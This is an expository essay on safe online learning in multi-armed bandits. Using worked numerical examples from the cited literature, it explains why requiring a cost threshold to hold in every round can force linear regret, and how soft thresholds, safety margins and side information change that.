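# Safety thresholds in online learning: why a guarantee at every round can force linear regret, and how a soft threshold restores learning

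## The learning problem, and two ways to respect a cost threshold

Online learning is the part of machine learning that deals with decisions made one after another, where each decision brings a return and some information for the next. Its simplest model is the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and doesn't know which pays best. The gambler has to use some pulls to find out and would like to use the rest on the best machine.

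In safe online learning, each choice has an unknown cost as well as an unknown return, and the learner must keep the cost under a fixed limit while still finding out what each choice costs. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025) gives the example of an adaptive clinical trial, which assigns each patient a dose, records the benefit and any adverse event, and must keep each patient's risk of such an event below a ceiling. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) gives a milder example, in which a company wants people to respond to its app notifications but must keep too many users from tiring of them and opting out.

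A safety threshold can apply to each decision separately or only to the long run, and this choice determines whether the learner can make lasting progress. In *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making*, Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) proved that a learner who guarantees safety in every round will in general lose a constant amount per round, however long it plays. They also found two ways to avoid this. The learner can tolerate a slowly growing total of violations, or it can start from a strategy known to be safe with room to spare. These results depend on what "safe" means, and researchers use "safe", "hard" and "soft" in several incompatible ways.

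### The protocol

Bernasconi and colleagues work with trees of successive decisions, but the difficulty appears even when each round consists of a single choice. There are K actions and T rounds. Each action a has a mean utility u(a) and a mean cost c(a), both between 0 and 1. These means don't change between rounds, and the learner generally doesn't know them. Round t goes as follows.

1. The learner chooses a strategy x_t, which is a probability distribution over the K actions. It may use everything it has observed in earlier rounds.
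2. It draws one action at random according to x_t and plays it.
3. It observes a noisy utility and a noisy cost for the action it played, and nothing about the others.

A strategy x has an expected utility u(x) and an expected cost c(x), which are the averages of the actions' mean utilities and mean costs, weighted by the probabilities in x. The learner knows a threshold γ, and a strategy is safe if c(x) ≤ γ. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same setup but allows any number of costs, each with its own threshold.

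The third step, called bandit feedback, matters a great deal for safety. If the learner gives an action probability 0.01 in every round, it has about 100 observations of that action's cost after 10,000 rounds. If it gives the action probability zero, it has none, and playing other actions doesn't help unless their costs are related. Pacchiano and colleagues, for example, describe each action by a list of features and let cost depend linearly on them, so playing one action can reveal something about another. With separate actions, the learner can find out whether an action is safe only by playing it with positive probability, when it may be unsafe.

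### Regret, and why linear regret is so bad

To measure how well a learner does, one compares it with somebody who knew all the means from the start and played the best safe strategy in every round. Call that strategy x⋆: among all x with c(x) ≤ γ, it has the highest u(x). The regret after T rounds is the utility that the learner gave up by comparison:

R_T = [u(x⋆) − u(x_1)] + [u(x⋆) − u(x_2)] + … + [u(x⋆) − u(x_T)]

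The formula contains mean utilities, so lucky or unlucky draws don't enter it directly.

In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner is compared with the best single action. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (Genalti, Stradi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this comparison no longer works with a cost threshold, because the best safe strategy is often a mixture of actions. Suppose γ = 0.5, one action has utility 0.3 and cost 0.2, and another has utility 0.9 and cost 0.8. Only the first action is safe on its own, and it earns 0.3. Choosing between the two with a fair coin has an expected cost of exactly 0.5 and earns 0.6 on average, twice as much. Any more weight on the second action would push the expected cost over the threshold, so the best safe strategy plays that action as often as the threshold permits.

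We judge a learner by how its regret grows with T. If R_T is of order √T, the total loss is about 100 after 10,000 rounds and about 1,000 after a million, or about 0.01 and 0.001 per round. Regret is called sublinear when this average loss tends to zero. For bandits without a cost constraint, the classical guarantee is √T up to logarithmic factors, so it is the natural benchmark here too.

Linear regret means that the average regret per round does not tend to zero. A learner that falls short of the best safe strategy by 0.25 per round has lost 2,500 after 10,000 rounds and 250,000 after a million. An algorithm can have linear regret without learning at all, by picking a mediocre safe action in the first round and playing it in every later round, whatever it observes. If a theorem shows that every algorithm must have linear regret, then even the best one improves on this by at most a constant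 factor. It may still learn something from its observations, but what it learns never closes the gap to the best safe strategy, and in this sense it learns nothing useful.

Regret can be negative because x⋆ has to be safe and x_t might not be. In the coin example, a learner that always plays the high-cost action earns 0.9 per round against the comparator's 0.6, so its regret is −0.3 per round even though it exceeds the threshold by 0.3 every time. Regret in a constrained problem therefore means very little without a measure of safety alongside it.

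### How sure can the learner be of a cost?

After n plays of an action, the learner's natural estimate of its cost is the average of the n observed costs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off that average can be. For n independent observations between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses the true mean by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Set this equal to the failure probability δ that one is prepared to accept, solve for ε, and the result is the confidence width

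ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean cost lies within ε of the observed average. For δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.14 after 100 plays and 0.014 after 10,000, so a hundred times as much data makes the interval ten times narrower.

That calculation covers a single interval, checked once. A safe learner checks intervals for every action in every round, and with a 5% chance of error each time, at least one error would soon be nearly certain. The usual remedy is a union bound, the fact that the probability of at least one error is no larger than the sum of the individual error probabilities. With two actions and up to 10,000 plays of each, the learner might use 20,000 intervals. If each fails with probability at most 0.05/20,000, then all of them hold together with probability at least 0.95.

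This has a limited effect because δ appears inside a logarithm. To tell a mean cost of 0.4 from one of 0.6, the learner needs a width just below 0.1. A single interval reaches that width after 185 plays, compared with 680 when all 20,000 intervals must be valid at once. Genalti and colleagues obtain their intervals from the same two ingredients but use a looser formula, √(4·ln(TKm/δ)/n) for m constraints, which would require about 5,160 plays to make the same distinction. That is many more plays in practice, but the rate is the same because the width shrinks as 1/√n in each version.

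The error in a mixed strategy's estimated cost is at most the average of the actions' widths, weighted by the probability of playing each action. If the learner has never played an action, that action's interval covers everything from 0 to 1.

### The hard threshold and the safety margin

Under the hard threshold, the learner must choose its strategies so that

P( c(x_t) ≤ γ for every t from 1 to T ) ≥ 1 − δ

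Because "for every t" is inside the probability, the condition applies to whole runs rather than to each round separately. With δ = 0.05, at least 95 out of 100 runs must, on average, have no unsafe strategy in any round. If each round had its own 5% allowance, a learner could choose an unsafe strategy in about 500 of 10,000 rounds and still comply. The condition does not limit how often or how badly the learner can be unsafe in the remaining 5% of runs.

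In round 1, the learner has no data, so all its cost intervals run from 0 to 1, but it still has to choose a safe strategy. It can only do so if somebody has told it about one. Pacchiano and colleagues call knowledge of a safe action "absolutely necessary" for this reason, and suggest thinking of that action as whatever the company or hospital already does.

How safe that known strategy is turns out to matter as much as its existence. Write x₀ for the known strategy. Its safety margin is

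λ = γ − c(x₀)

so that with γ = 0.5, a known strategy of expected cost 0.3 has a margin of 0.2. The notation λ is that of Bernasconi and colleagues; Pacchiano and colleagues call the same quantity the safety gap, and elsewhere it goes by "slack" or "Slater parameter". Slater's condition, a term from optimisation theory, is the assumption that some strategy with a positive margin exists. This is weaker than what the hard threshold needs. Bollini and colleagues list two assumptions separately, that such a strategy exists and that the learner knows it, and only the second is of any use in the first round.

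If λ = 0, the known strategy x₀ is exactly at the threshold. The learner can then comply with the hard threshold in every round by repeating x₀, but Bernasconi and colleagues showed that sublinear regret cannot be achieved in this case.

### The soft threshold

The soft threshold puts a limit on the sum of all violations and leaves individual rounds alone. Define the cumulative violation as

V_T = max(0, c(x_1) − γ) + max(0, c(x_2) − γ) + … + max(0, c(x_T) − γ)

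A round with a safe strategy adds zero to V_T, and a round with an unsafe one adds the amount by which its expected cost exceeds γ. The learner meets the soft threshold if V_T grows more slowly than T, written V_T = o(T), so that the average violation per round tends to zero. In Bernasconi and colleagues' version, this too has to hold with high probability. The aim is to keep V_T and R_T sublinear at the same time, because either is easy to keep low alone. A learner can avoid violations by always playing a known safe strategy, or keep regret low by playing the most useful action regardless of cost.

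Both thresholds constrain the cumulative violation V_T. The hard threshold requires V_T to be zero with probability at least 1 − δ, while the soft one lets it grow. For example, a learner whose expected cost in round t is γ + 0.5/√t is unsafe in every round, yet it satisfies the soft threshold because its V_T grows like √T, reaching only about 99 after 10,000 rounds. Another learner might have an expected cost of 1 against a threshold of 0.5 for the first 200 rounds, then be safe for the remaining 9,800. Its V_T would be 100, almost the same as the first learner's. The difference between the two learners may matter little to the notification company, but in a clinical trial it would probably matter to the first 200 patients.

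A soft threshold thus gives assurance about the long run but very little about any particular round. In exchange, the learner can try things at the start without knowing a safe strategy in round 1.

### Demands that look alike

Several other conditions are similar enough to these two that a careless reader could mistake a theorem about one for a theorem about another. Three rounds, with γ = 0.5 throughout, are enough to distinguish them.

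Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the learner's strategies in three rounds have expected costs of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. The differences from the threshold are −0.3, +0.1 and +0.2. Their sum, the net violation, is zero because the first round's low cost offsets the excess in the other two. The cumulative violation V_T counts the first round as zero, so it is 0.3. *Online Convex Optimization with Hard Constraints* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme example, in which the differences are −1,000 followed by a thousand ones. The net violation never rises above zero, but the learner breaks the constraint in every round after the first, and V_T reaches 1,000.

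Net violation is a good measure for some purposes. A firm that underspends its advertising budget in March can spend the difference in April, and Guo and colleagues count budgets among the constraints for which cancellation is natural. Cancellation makes no sense for harm to different people, because extra care for the first patient does not protect the third. Hu and colleagues notice that cancellation can also happen within a round. If half of all patients are frail, and a treatment rule has a risk of 0.7 for them and 0.3 for everyone else, the average risk of 0.5 looks acceptable, although the rule is unsafe for every frail patient. They therefore require the threshold to hold for each type of patient separately. Published guarantees still commonly allow cancellation. According to *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), a line of algorithms typically controls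 only net violation when an adversary may change the costs from round to round.

V_T counts expected costs, not realised ones. Suppose the cost is 1 if a patient suffers an adverse event and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is 0.5. If the learner chooses a strategy with an event probability of 0.4 three times in a row, all three choices are safe. V_T is therefore zero even if the realised costs are 0, 1 and 0. The chance of at least one event in the three rounds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Conversely, three rounds with an unsafe strategy of expected cost 0.6 add 0.3 to V_T even if no event occurs, which happens about 6% of the time. So a guarantee on expected cost, even a hard one, limits the risks the learner takes but does not rule out adverse events.

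Whether that is good enough depends on how much outcomes vary. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, argue that it isn't when the action affects the spread of outcomes, as when a higher dose makes the patient's response less predictable as well as more toxic on average. They instead require the realised cost to stay below the threshold with probability at least 1 − δ in each round, and they design an algorithm for that case. Their δ covers the randomness of the outcome, which would remain even if the learner knew every mean exactly. A separate δ′ covers the risk that the learner has estimated the cost wrongly. In the hard threshold defined above, δ covers only the risk that misleading data produce a wrong estimate, so bad outcomes from safe strategies don't count against it.

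A cost threshold can apply to the expected cost of the learner's strategy or to the mean cost of each action it plays. Take the two actions from earlier, with mean costs of 0.2 and 0.8, and suppose that the learner tosses its fair coin in each of three rounds and draws the higher-cost action, then the lower-cost one, then the higher-cost one again. The strategy has an expected cost of 0.5 each time, so all three rounds are safe. If every action played had to be safe, the first and third rounds would each exceed the threshold by 0.3. Pacchiano and colleagues begin with this stricter version, find that it tends to make learners overly conservative, and then relax it to a condition on the average over the learner's own random draw. They note that the stricter version is impossible to solve for separate actions with nothing in common. This is because the learner can't reduce the risk of first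 playing an unfamiliar action by giving it a small probability.

The definitions of the hard and soft thresholds above use the relaxed version, as do Bollini and colleagues and Genalti and colleagues. The obvious objection is that the patient who receives the dangerous dose gets no benefit from the fact that a coin might have landed the other way. I don't think this is a technicality, but in the trial setting there is a reply with some force. Before the draw, each patient faces the same overall risk, and the trial has kept that risk below its ceiling.

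### A warning about names

Guo and colleagues use "hard constraint" to mean that V_T, the total violation without cancellation, must be small, and "soft constraint" to mean that the net violation must be small. Others who work on online convex optimisation, a neighbouring field in which the learner picks points from a convex set, use the terms the same way. Their hard constraint still limits a running total, so a learner can meet it and be unsafe in many rounds. The hard threshold of Bernasconi and colleagues rules this out.

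| What the learner must achieve | Bernasconi and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Every strategy safe in all T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ | hard threshold | no separate name |
| Sum of violations small, safe rounds counted as zero | soft threshold | hard constraint |
| Sum of violations small, safe rounds cancel unsafe ones | no separate name | soft constraint |

A result for "hard constraints" with, say, √T violation therefore doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. It belongs in the middle row.

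### Two actions and one unknown cost

The smallest case in which the two thresholds differ has two actions. The cost threshold is γ = 0.5, there are T = 10,000 rounds, and the allowed failure probability is δ = 0.05.

| | Mean utility | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.25 | 0.5, known to the learner |
| Action 2 | 0.75 | either 0.4 or 0.6, unknown to the learner |

Action 1 is safe, with a safety margin of zero. Action 2 is three times as useful. Each play of Action 2 returns a noisy cost, so one observation isn't enough to tell which of the two values is true.

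If action 2 costs 0.4, the best safe strategy is to play it in every round, for a utility of 0.75. If it costs 0.6, a strategy that plays it with probability q has an expected cost of 0.5 + 0.1q, which is above the threshold for any q greater than zero. The only safe strategy is then to play action 1 in every round, for a utility of 0.25. At the start of round 1, the learner has no evidence about which of the two costs is the true one.

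## Why a guarantee at every round forces linear regret

The learner in the two-action example can meet the hard threshold by playing action 1 in all 10,000 rounds. If action 2 has a cost of 0.6, this is also the best the learner can do. If action 2 has a cost of 0.4, the learner loses 0.5 of utility per round, or 5,000 in total. To avoid this loss, an algorithm would have to find out which case it is in and switch to action 2 when that is safe. Bernasconi and colleagues proved that this cannot be done in general, because any algorithm that is safe at every round with high probability has linear regret.

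Bernasconi and colleagues show that if the safety margin λ is 0, then R_T = Θ(T), meaning that for large T the regret lies between two positive constant multiples of T. The upper bound holds for any learner, because utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the loss per round is therefore at most 1. The theorem's main contribution is the lower bound, which shows that regret grows at least linearly in T.

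In the theorem, "in general" means that every algorithm with the guarantee has linear regret in some problem, though not in every problem. For example, a learner that always plays action 1 has no regret if action 2 has a cost of 0.6. But the problem where an algorithm's regret is linear can't be ruled out beforehand.

The theorem is about trees of decisions, and a single choice is the smallest such tree, so the two-action example is enough to prove it.

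### Two environments that look the same

Action 2 has a cost of 0.6 in the high-cost environment and 0.4 in the low-cost environment. The two environments are otherwise identical, including the noise in what the learner observes when it plays action 1. We can even tell the learner both utilities, the threshold, the number of rounds and the two possible costs of action 2, so the only thing it doesn't know is which cost is the true one.

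In the costly environment, any weight on action 2 puts a strategy over the threshold. The hard threshold requires that, in at least 95% of runs, the learner's strategy be safe in every round. In those runs, the learner therefore gives action 2 no weight and never plays it.

Suppose two copies of the same learner run, one in each environment, with the same internal coin tosses and the same noise whenever both play action 1. In round 1 neither copy has any data, so they choose the same strategy. If that strategy gives action 2 no weight, both play action 1, observe the same utility and cost, and enter round 2 with the same data, so they choose the same strategy again. The copies behave identically until they play action 2, because the environments differ only in that action.

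It follows that if the copy in the environment where action 2 is unsafe never takes that action during a run, neither does the copy in the environment where it is safe. The learner must avoid action 2 throughout at least 95% of runs in the first environment, so it also avoids it throughout at least 95% of runs in the second, where action 2 is three times as useful as action 1.

In each of those runs the learner earns 0.25 per round while the best safe strategy earns 0.75, so its regret is 5,000. In the remaining runs its regret can't be negative, because 0.75 is the most that any strategy earns here. The expected regret in the cheap environment is therefore at least

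0.95 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,750

and, with Δ for the difference in utility between the two actions, the general bound is

E[R_T] ≥ (1 − δ) · Δ · T

This is linear in T. At least 95% of runs have a regret of exactly 5,000, so the linear regret doesn't come from averaging over a few disastrous runs.

The learner incurs this loss in the environment where every action is safe, so it could have played action 2 from the first round without violating the safety threshold. It avoids action 2 because that action would violate the threshold in the other environment, and avoiding it also prevents the learner from finding out which environment it is in.

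### What a larger δ buys

Raising the failure probability δ, which allows the learner to be unsafe in some runs, lowers the regret bound only in proportion to 1 − δ. The bound therefore stays linear in the number of rounds for any fixed δ below 1.

| Allowed failure probability δ | Least expected regret, 10,000 rounds | Least expected regret, 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4,950 | 495,000 |
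| 0.05 | 4,750 | 475,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 5,000 |

The values in each row grow a hundredfold when the number of rounds does. In this example, the average loss tends to zero only if δ approaches 1 as T grows, and such a guarantee would permit unsafe strategies in almost every run.

The bound of 4,750 is also achievable. A learner can roll a twenty-sided die before round 1, then play action 2 in every round if it rolls a 20 and action 1 in every round otherwise. In the costly environment, this learner is unsafe in 5% of runs, which δ = 0.05 allows. In the cheap environment, it has no regret in 5% of runs and a regret of 5,000 in the rest, for an average of 4,750. It ignores all its observations, yet no algorithm that meets the hard threshold in both environments can have lower average regret in the cheap one.

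More computing power or a better statistical method would make no difference, because the proof assumes only that the learner chooses its strategies from its data and perhaps some random numbers of its own. A longer run doesn't help either, because even a million rounds of action 1 produce only observations of a cost already known at the start, not of the cost the learner needs.

The learner also cannot try action 2 briefly and stop if the results look bad. In the costly environment, giving action 2 any weight in round 1 breaks the hard threshold for that run, whatever the learner does in the other 9,999 rounds.

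### Is a zero margin realistic?

The proof relies on action 1 having a cost of exactly 0.5. If its cost were below the threshold, the learner could give action 2 a small weight, remain safe in both environments and collect the data it needs. A similar condition appears in online convex optimisation. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (2025) presents an algorithm that has regret of order √T and satisfies its constraint at every round, but lists as a drawback that the learner must start from a point it knows to be strictly inside the limit.

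A natural way to set a safety threshold is to require that a new policy be no worse than the current one. For example, a hospital might accept a new treatment on condition that its risk doesn't exceed that of the standard treatment. If the standard treatment is also the only one known to be safe, its margin is zero by construction, and the theorem applies. If people always set thresholds without reference to what they already do, the margin would rarely be exactly zero, because risk is measured on a continuous scale, and one could dismiss the theorem as a result about a coincidence.

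Such a rule can prevent the hospital from ever adopting a treatment that is both safer and better, even though it doesn't require any improvement in safety. This can happen if the rule applies at every round and using the current treatment provides no information about the new one's risk.

### A safe alternative that the learner can't identify

In the environment where action 2 is safe, its mean cost is 0.4, which leaves a safety margin of 0.1. Slater's condition, that some strategy has a positive margin, therefore holds there. The learner still does badly because it doesn't know that action 2 has a margin, and so can't use it.

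One fair objection is that the mere existence of a strictly safe strategy would be useful if the learner were assured of it. In the costly environment no strategy has a positive margin, since action 1 has the lowest cost, 0.5. A learner assured that Slater's condition holds could therefore rule out that environment and play action 2 from round 1.

This happens only because there is a single candidate. If we add an action 3 with the same utility as action 2 (0.75), where one of the two has a cost of 0.4 and the other 0.8, the learner doesn't know which is which. But it does know that a strategy with a margin of 0.1 exists in both environments.

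Write q₂ and q₃ for the weights that a strategy gives to actions 2 and 3, with the rest on action 1. If action 2 is the cheap one, the expected cost is

0.5 − 0.1q₂ + 0.3q₃

so the strategy is safe only if q₂ is at least three times q₃. If action 3 is the cheap one, q₃ must be at least three times q₂. No strategy meets both conditions unless both weights are zero. The first time that the learner gives weight to either action, its strategy is therefore unsafe in at least one of the two environments. Until then it has seen only the results of action 1, which are the same in both.

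The hard threshold allows a 5% chance of an unsafe strategy in each environment, so the learner's chance of ever giving weight to action 2 or action 3 is at most 5% + 5% = 10%. In at least 90% of runs, it plays action 1 throughout and loses 0.5 per round, so its expected regret is at least 0.9 × 5,000 = 4,500.

With three actions, the learner has linear regret whichever environment it is in, whereas with two it had linear regret in the cheap environment and possibly none in the costly one.

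This example deliberately gives the dangerous action a cost of 0.8. If the cost were 0.6, an equal mixture of actions 2 and 3 would have an expected cost of exactly 0.5 in both environments. The learner could play that mixture from round 1 and earn 0.75 per round with no regret, even without knowing which action was dangerous. Whether such a safe mixture exists depends on the numbers, so an impossibility result needs a condition on the whole set of strategies, not just on the size of one action's margin. In some problems, the set of strategies known to be safe can never grow.

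### What side information changes

The easiest claim in the proof to break is that both environments produce the same data while the learner plays action 1. This holds when the learner observes only the result of the action it plays, and that result reveals nothing about the other action. *A Primal-Dual Approach for Online Learning in Constrained Tree-Form Sequential Decision Problems* (Pocelli, 2026) contrasts this bandit feedback with expert feedback, in which the learner sees the results of every available action. A driver who takes the same road each day but hears traffic reports about the alternative has expert feedback.

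With expert feedback, the two-action example becomes easy. The learner plays action 1 for 461 rounds, watches the cost of action 2 in each of them, and then switches for good if the observed average is below 0.5. In either environment the average would have to be off by at least 0.1 for the learner to decide wrongly. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of that to

exp(−2 × 461 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.0001

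The learner makes this check only once, so it needs no union bound over rounds. In the costly environment, it is now safe throughout with about 99.99% probability, far above the required 95%. In the cheap environment, it loses 0.5 in each of the first 461 rounds and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to switch, so its expected regret is about 231. Over a million rounds, with an error probability of one in a million, the waiting period rises to 691 rounds and the expected regret to about 346, whereas under bandit feedback the expected regret would be at least 475,000.

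Weaker information is also enough. Suppose each patient on the standard treatment takes a blood test that comes back positive 52% of the time if the new treatment is dangerous and 48% of the time if it isn't. A single result is very weak evidence, but over a million patients, the learner could watch the first 17,270 results, decide whether the new treatment is dangerous with an error probability of one in a million, and have an expected regret of about 8,600. A signal of any fixed strength is enough to make regret sublinear, provided it arrives while the learner plays only action 1.

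The learner can also use data from before round 1. If the hospital has 461 reliable records of patients who received the new treatment elsewhere, the learner can decide immediately. Patients still took the risk of the first doses, but outside the trial to which the hard threshold applies.

A prior belief helps only if the guarantee can be averaged over it. Suppose an expert is 96% sure that action 2 costs 0.4. Under an averaged guarantee, the learner could play action 2 in every round, because the chance of being unsafe would be 4%. The hard threshold must hold in whichever environment is the true one, and if the cost is 0.6, a learner that trusts the expert is unsafe in every run. The theorem doesn't apply to a learner that accepts the averaged guarantee, but that guarantee is only as reliable as the expert.

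Much of the work on staying safe from the first round relies on one action giving information about the costs of others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) attributes the success of earlier methods in reinforcement learning, where a decision also affects later situations, to the assumptions that the learner knows some safe actions and that features describe situations and actions. The features let the learner estimate costs in the directions that the safe actions reveal. The paper itself assumes no known safe action, keeps only a regularity condition on the cost functions, and aims to make violations small.

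### What it costs to try an action in an ordinary bandit

An ordinary bandit learner starts out knowing just as little but does not have this problem. Suppose the example has no costs, action 1 has a known utility of 0.5, and action 2 has a utility of either 0.4 or 0.6. A learner that never tries action 2 never finds out which, and it loses 0.1 per round if the utility is 0.6.

But here the learner is free to play action 2 in the first 461 rounds and then keep whichever action looks better. If action 2 is worse, the experiment adds 461 × 0.1, or about 46, to the regret, and the chance of a wrong decision adds only about 0.1 to the expected regret. Over a million rounds, the experiment takes 691 plays and adds about 69. Pocelli describes the usual task of a bandit learner as balancing exploitation, which means choosing actions that yield high utility, against exploration, which means playing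 less familiar actions to learn about them. This balance is possible because the learner can recover in later rounds the utility it gives up by exploring in early ones.

Under the hard threshold, exploration costs safety as well, and later rounds can't make up for that.

The cautious learner's linear regret isn't explained just by its being compared with a strategy chosen with full knowledge of the costs. An ordinary bandit learner is compared with an equally well-informed strategy, and its average regret still tends to zero. A hospital that keeps to its standard treatment because it doesn't know the costs has hardly done anything wrong, but its patients still lose utility. In the low-cost environment, 10,000 of them receive a treatment worth 0.25 when a safe one worth 0.75 was available.

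To stay safe at every round, the main algorithm in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) plays only within a pessimistic set, which contains the actions that are safe under every cost function still compatible with the data. Its regret bound is the regret of an ordinary online learning method plus terms that come from staying inside this set while learning about the costs. A second version of the algorithm drops the pessimistic set, which removes the extra terms, but it guarantees safety only for the sum of the constraint values over all rounds.

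Genalti and colleagues, who have algorithms for both kinds of constraint, call soft constraints "technically easier" than hard ones. The difference is larger with a zero margin and no side information, where algorithms for the soft problem achieve regret of order √T but, as the two-action example shows, the hard problem may have no algorithm with sublinear regret.

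## When the set of safe actions cannot grow

In the three-action example, the learner was stuck when the dangerous action had a cost of 0.8 but not when it had a cost of 0.6, even though the known action was the same in both cases. Whether a learner can get away from its starting point depends on all the cost functions it still considers possible, not just the known action's cost. Karthik Sridharan and Seung Won Wilson Yoo turned this into a general condition in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*.

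In their setting, the learner knows an initial set of safe actions and a class of cost functions that contains the true one, such as all linear functions or a finite list. After each round it can work out the utility of every action, including those it didn't play, but it observes only a noisy cost for the action it played. Linear regret therefore comes only from not knowing the costs. Every action the learner plays must be safe, not just the average over its random draw. We can cover the version with expected costs by treating each strategy as an action, as long as "knowing its cost" includes knowing the costs of the actions it mixes.

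### Three properties of a trap

The condition concerns a set of actions that we can call a trapping set. It has three properties.

1. Every action in the set is safe.
2. Knowing the exact cost of every action in the set would not certify any action outside it. For each outside action, some cost function in the class agrees with the true one everywhere in the set and makes that action unsafe.
3. The best action in the set earns at least c* less than the best safe action, where c* is a positive constant.

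Suppose somebody tells the learner before round 1 that the whole set is safe. As long as it plays inside the set, the most it can ever learn is the exact costs there. Whichever outside action it considers, a cost function that fits all its data makes that action unsafe, so it never has grounds to leave. It loses at least c* in every round, and Sridharan and Yoo conclude that

R_T ≥ c* · T

In the two-action example, where c* = 0.5, action 1 forms a trapping set by itself if action 2 has a cost of 0.4. If action 2 has a cost of 0.6, there is no trap, because action 1 is already the best safe choice. In the three-action example with a dangerous cost of 0.6, action 1 does not form a trapping set by itself. An equal mixture of the two unfamiliar actions is safe under both possible cost functions, so the learner can certify that mixture knowing only the cost of action 1.

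The number of known safe actions doesn't matter if none of them reveals anything about the better action. In that case, a hospital that knows fifty safe treatments is no more able to establish that the better treatment is safe than a hospital that knows only one.

### What staying safe costs and what it reveals

It usually isn't obvious from a problem's description whether the problem contains a trapping set. Sridharan and Yoo look for one with a quantity V_κ. They compute it in each round from the pessimistic set described earlier and an optimistic set, which contains every action that might be safe given the data so far.

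An ordinary online learning method recommends a strategy over the optimistic set. This strategy has good utility but may be unsafe, so the learner replaces it with a strategy over the pessimistic set. The price of the replacement is

V_κ = (utility lost by the replacement) − κ × (disagreement about the replacement's cost)

where the learner chooses the replacement that makes V_κ as small as possible. The disagreement about an action is the largest difference between the costs that two compatible cost functions give it. If they all agree, playing the action teaches the learner nothing about which of them is true. The positive number κ sets how much lost utility the learner accepts for a unit of information.

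In the two-action example, the method recommends action 2, and the only certified replacement is action 1. Switching to action 1 loses 0.5 of utility, and there is no disagreement about that loss, so V_κ is 0.5 in every round for any κ.

Now suppose instead that action 1 has a cost of 0.3 when action 2 has a cost of 0.4, and a cost of 0.5 when action 2 has a cost of 0.6. Action 1 is safe in both cases, and the two cost functions disagree about it by 0.2. With κ = 2.5,

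V_κ = 0.5 − 2.5 × 0.2 = 0

The learner can play action 1 until it can tell 0.3 from 0.5, which either certifies action 2 or rules it out. After that, it no longer has to replace the recommended action with a worse one, so V_κ stays at zero.

The regret bound for Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm is the sum of V_κ over all rounds, plus κ times the total disagreement about the actions played, plus the regret of the ordinary method, plus a term of order √T. The total disagreement depends on the eluder dimension of the class. Roughly, this is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's cost can still differ noticeably from what a learner would predict after seeing the costs of all the earlier ones. For a finite class it is at most the number of functions minus one. For linear functions of d variables it is of order d·log(1/ε), where ε is the smallest difference that counts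 as noticeable. In both cases the total disagreement grows sublinearly, so the regret is sublinear if a fixed κ keeps V_κ at or below zero and the ordinary method's regret is sublinear.

Conversely, their lower bound shows that if the average of V_κ tends to a positive limit for some κ as the number of rounds grows, then no algorithm that is safe at every round with high probability has sublinear regret. The proof uses a learner that always plays the certified action with the most disagreement. It measures the costs of its certified actions more and more precisely and certifies new actions whenever the data allow. If no certified action ever comes within c* of the best safe action, then the set of all actions it ever certifies is a trapping set.

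Because the observations are noisy, the disagreement within this set shrinks towards zero but doesn't reach it in any finite number of rounds, so the lower bound is only asymptotic. A learner whose V_κ has averaged 0.5 over 10,000 rounds might still be about to certify a much better action. But once we know that a trapping set exists, the bound c*T applies to any number of rounds.

Sridharan and Yoo keep utilities fixed in the theorem and even let the learner know the utility of the best safe action. They also assume that every unsafe action has this same utility. Without an assumption like this, V_κ could be large merely because the ordinary method recommends an unsafe action that has higher utility than any safe action.

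### Costs that are easy to learn from the wrong starting point

The set of safe actions can fail to grow even when the class of cost functions is simple. Sridharan and Yoo give an example in which each action is a vector a, and its cost is the inner product f·a with an unknown vector f of length at most 1. An action is safe if f·a ≤ 0. At the start, the learner knows only that the zero vector is safe.

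This class is easy to learn without the safety constraint. In two dimensions, the learner could play (1, 0) and (0, 1) a few hundred times each and average the results to estimate both coordinates of f. Under the constraint, the learner can't certify any nonzero action a as safe, however short the vector, because f might point in the same direction as a and make f·a positive. The pessimistic set therefore contains only the zero vector in round 1. Since f·0 = 0 for every f, playing the zero vector produces only noise, and the set stays the same in every later round.

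Suppose that actions have length at most 1, the true f is (1, 0), and the utility of an action is its second coordinate. The action (0, 1) is then safe and earns 1 per round, while the learner earns 0, so its regret grows by 1 each round. The eluder dimension is small here, but it only limits how often the learner's predictions can be wrong on the actions it plays, and doesn't determine whether the safe actions can reveal any errors. Sridharan and Yoo conclude that a guarantee at every round needs an assumption about the initial safe set as well as one about the function class.

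The example depends on every action having to be safe. If the threshold applied to the expected cost of a strategy, the learner could choose between a and −a by tossing a fair coin. Their costs cancel, so the strategy's expected cost is zero under every f, and each draw gives a noisy measurement of f·a. The learner could find f this way without choosing an unsafe strategy, although about half of the actions it played would be unsafe.

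### How high must "high probability" be?

Sridharan and Yoo argue that a learner that is safe with high probability can't try any action outside a trapping set, because each one might be unsafe. Their claim holds only if the allowed failure probability δ is small enough, as a case they don't consider shows.

Suppose a known safe action earns 0.25 and K = 20 other actions each earn 0.75. Exactly one of the 20 is unsafe, the learner doesn't know which, and every action it plays must be safe. The learner learns nothing about the others by playing the known action, so it can never be sure that any of them is safe. The known action is therefore a trapping set with c* = 0.5, and the bound c*T would give a regret of 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

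But the learner can pick one of the 20 actions at random before round 1 and play it in every round. Whichever action is unsafe, the learner picks it with probability 1/20, so it meets the hard threshold with δ = 0.05. Its regret is zero.

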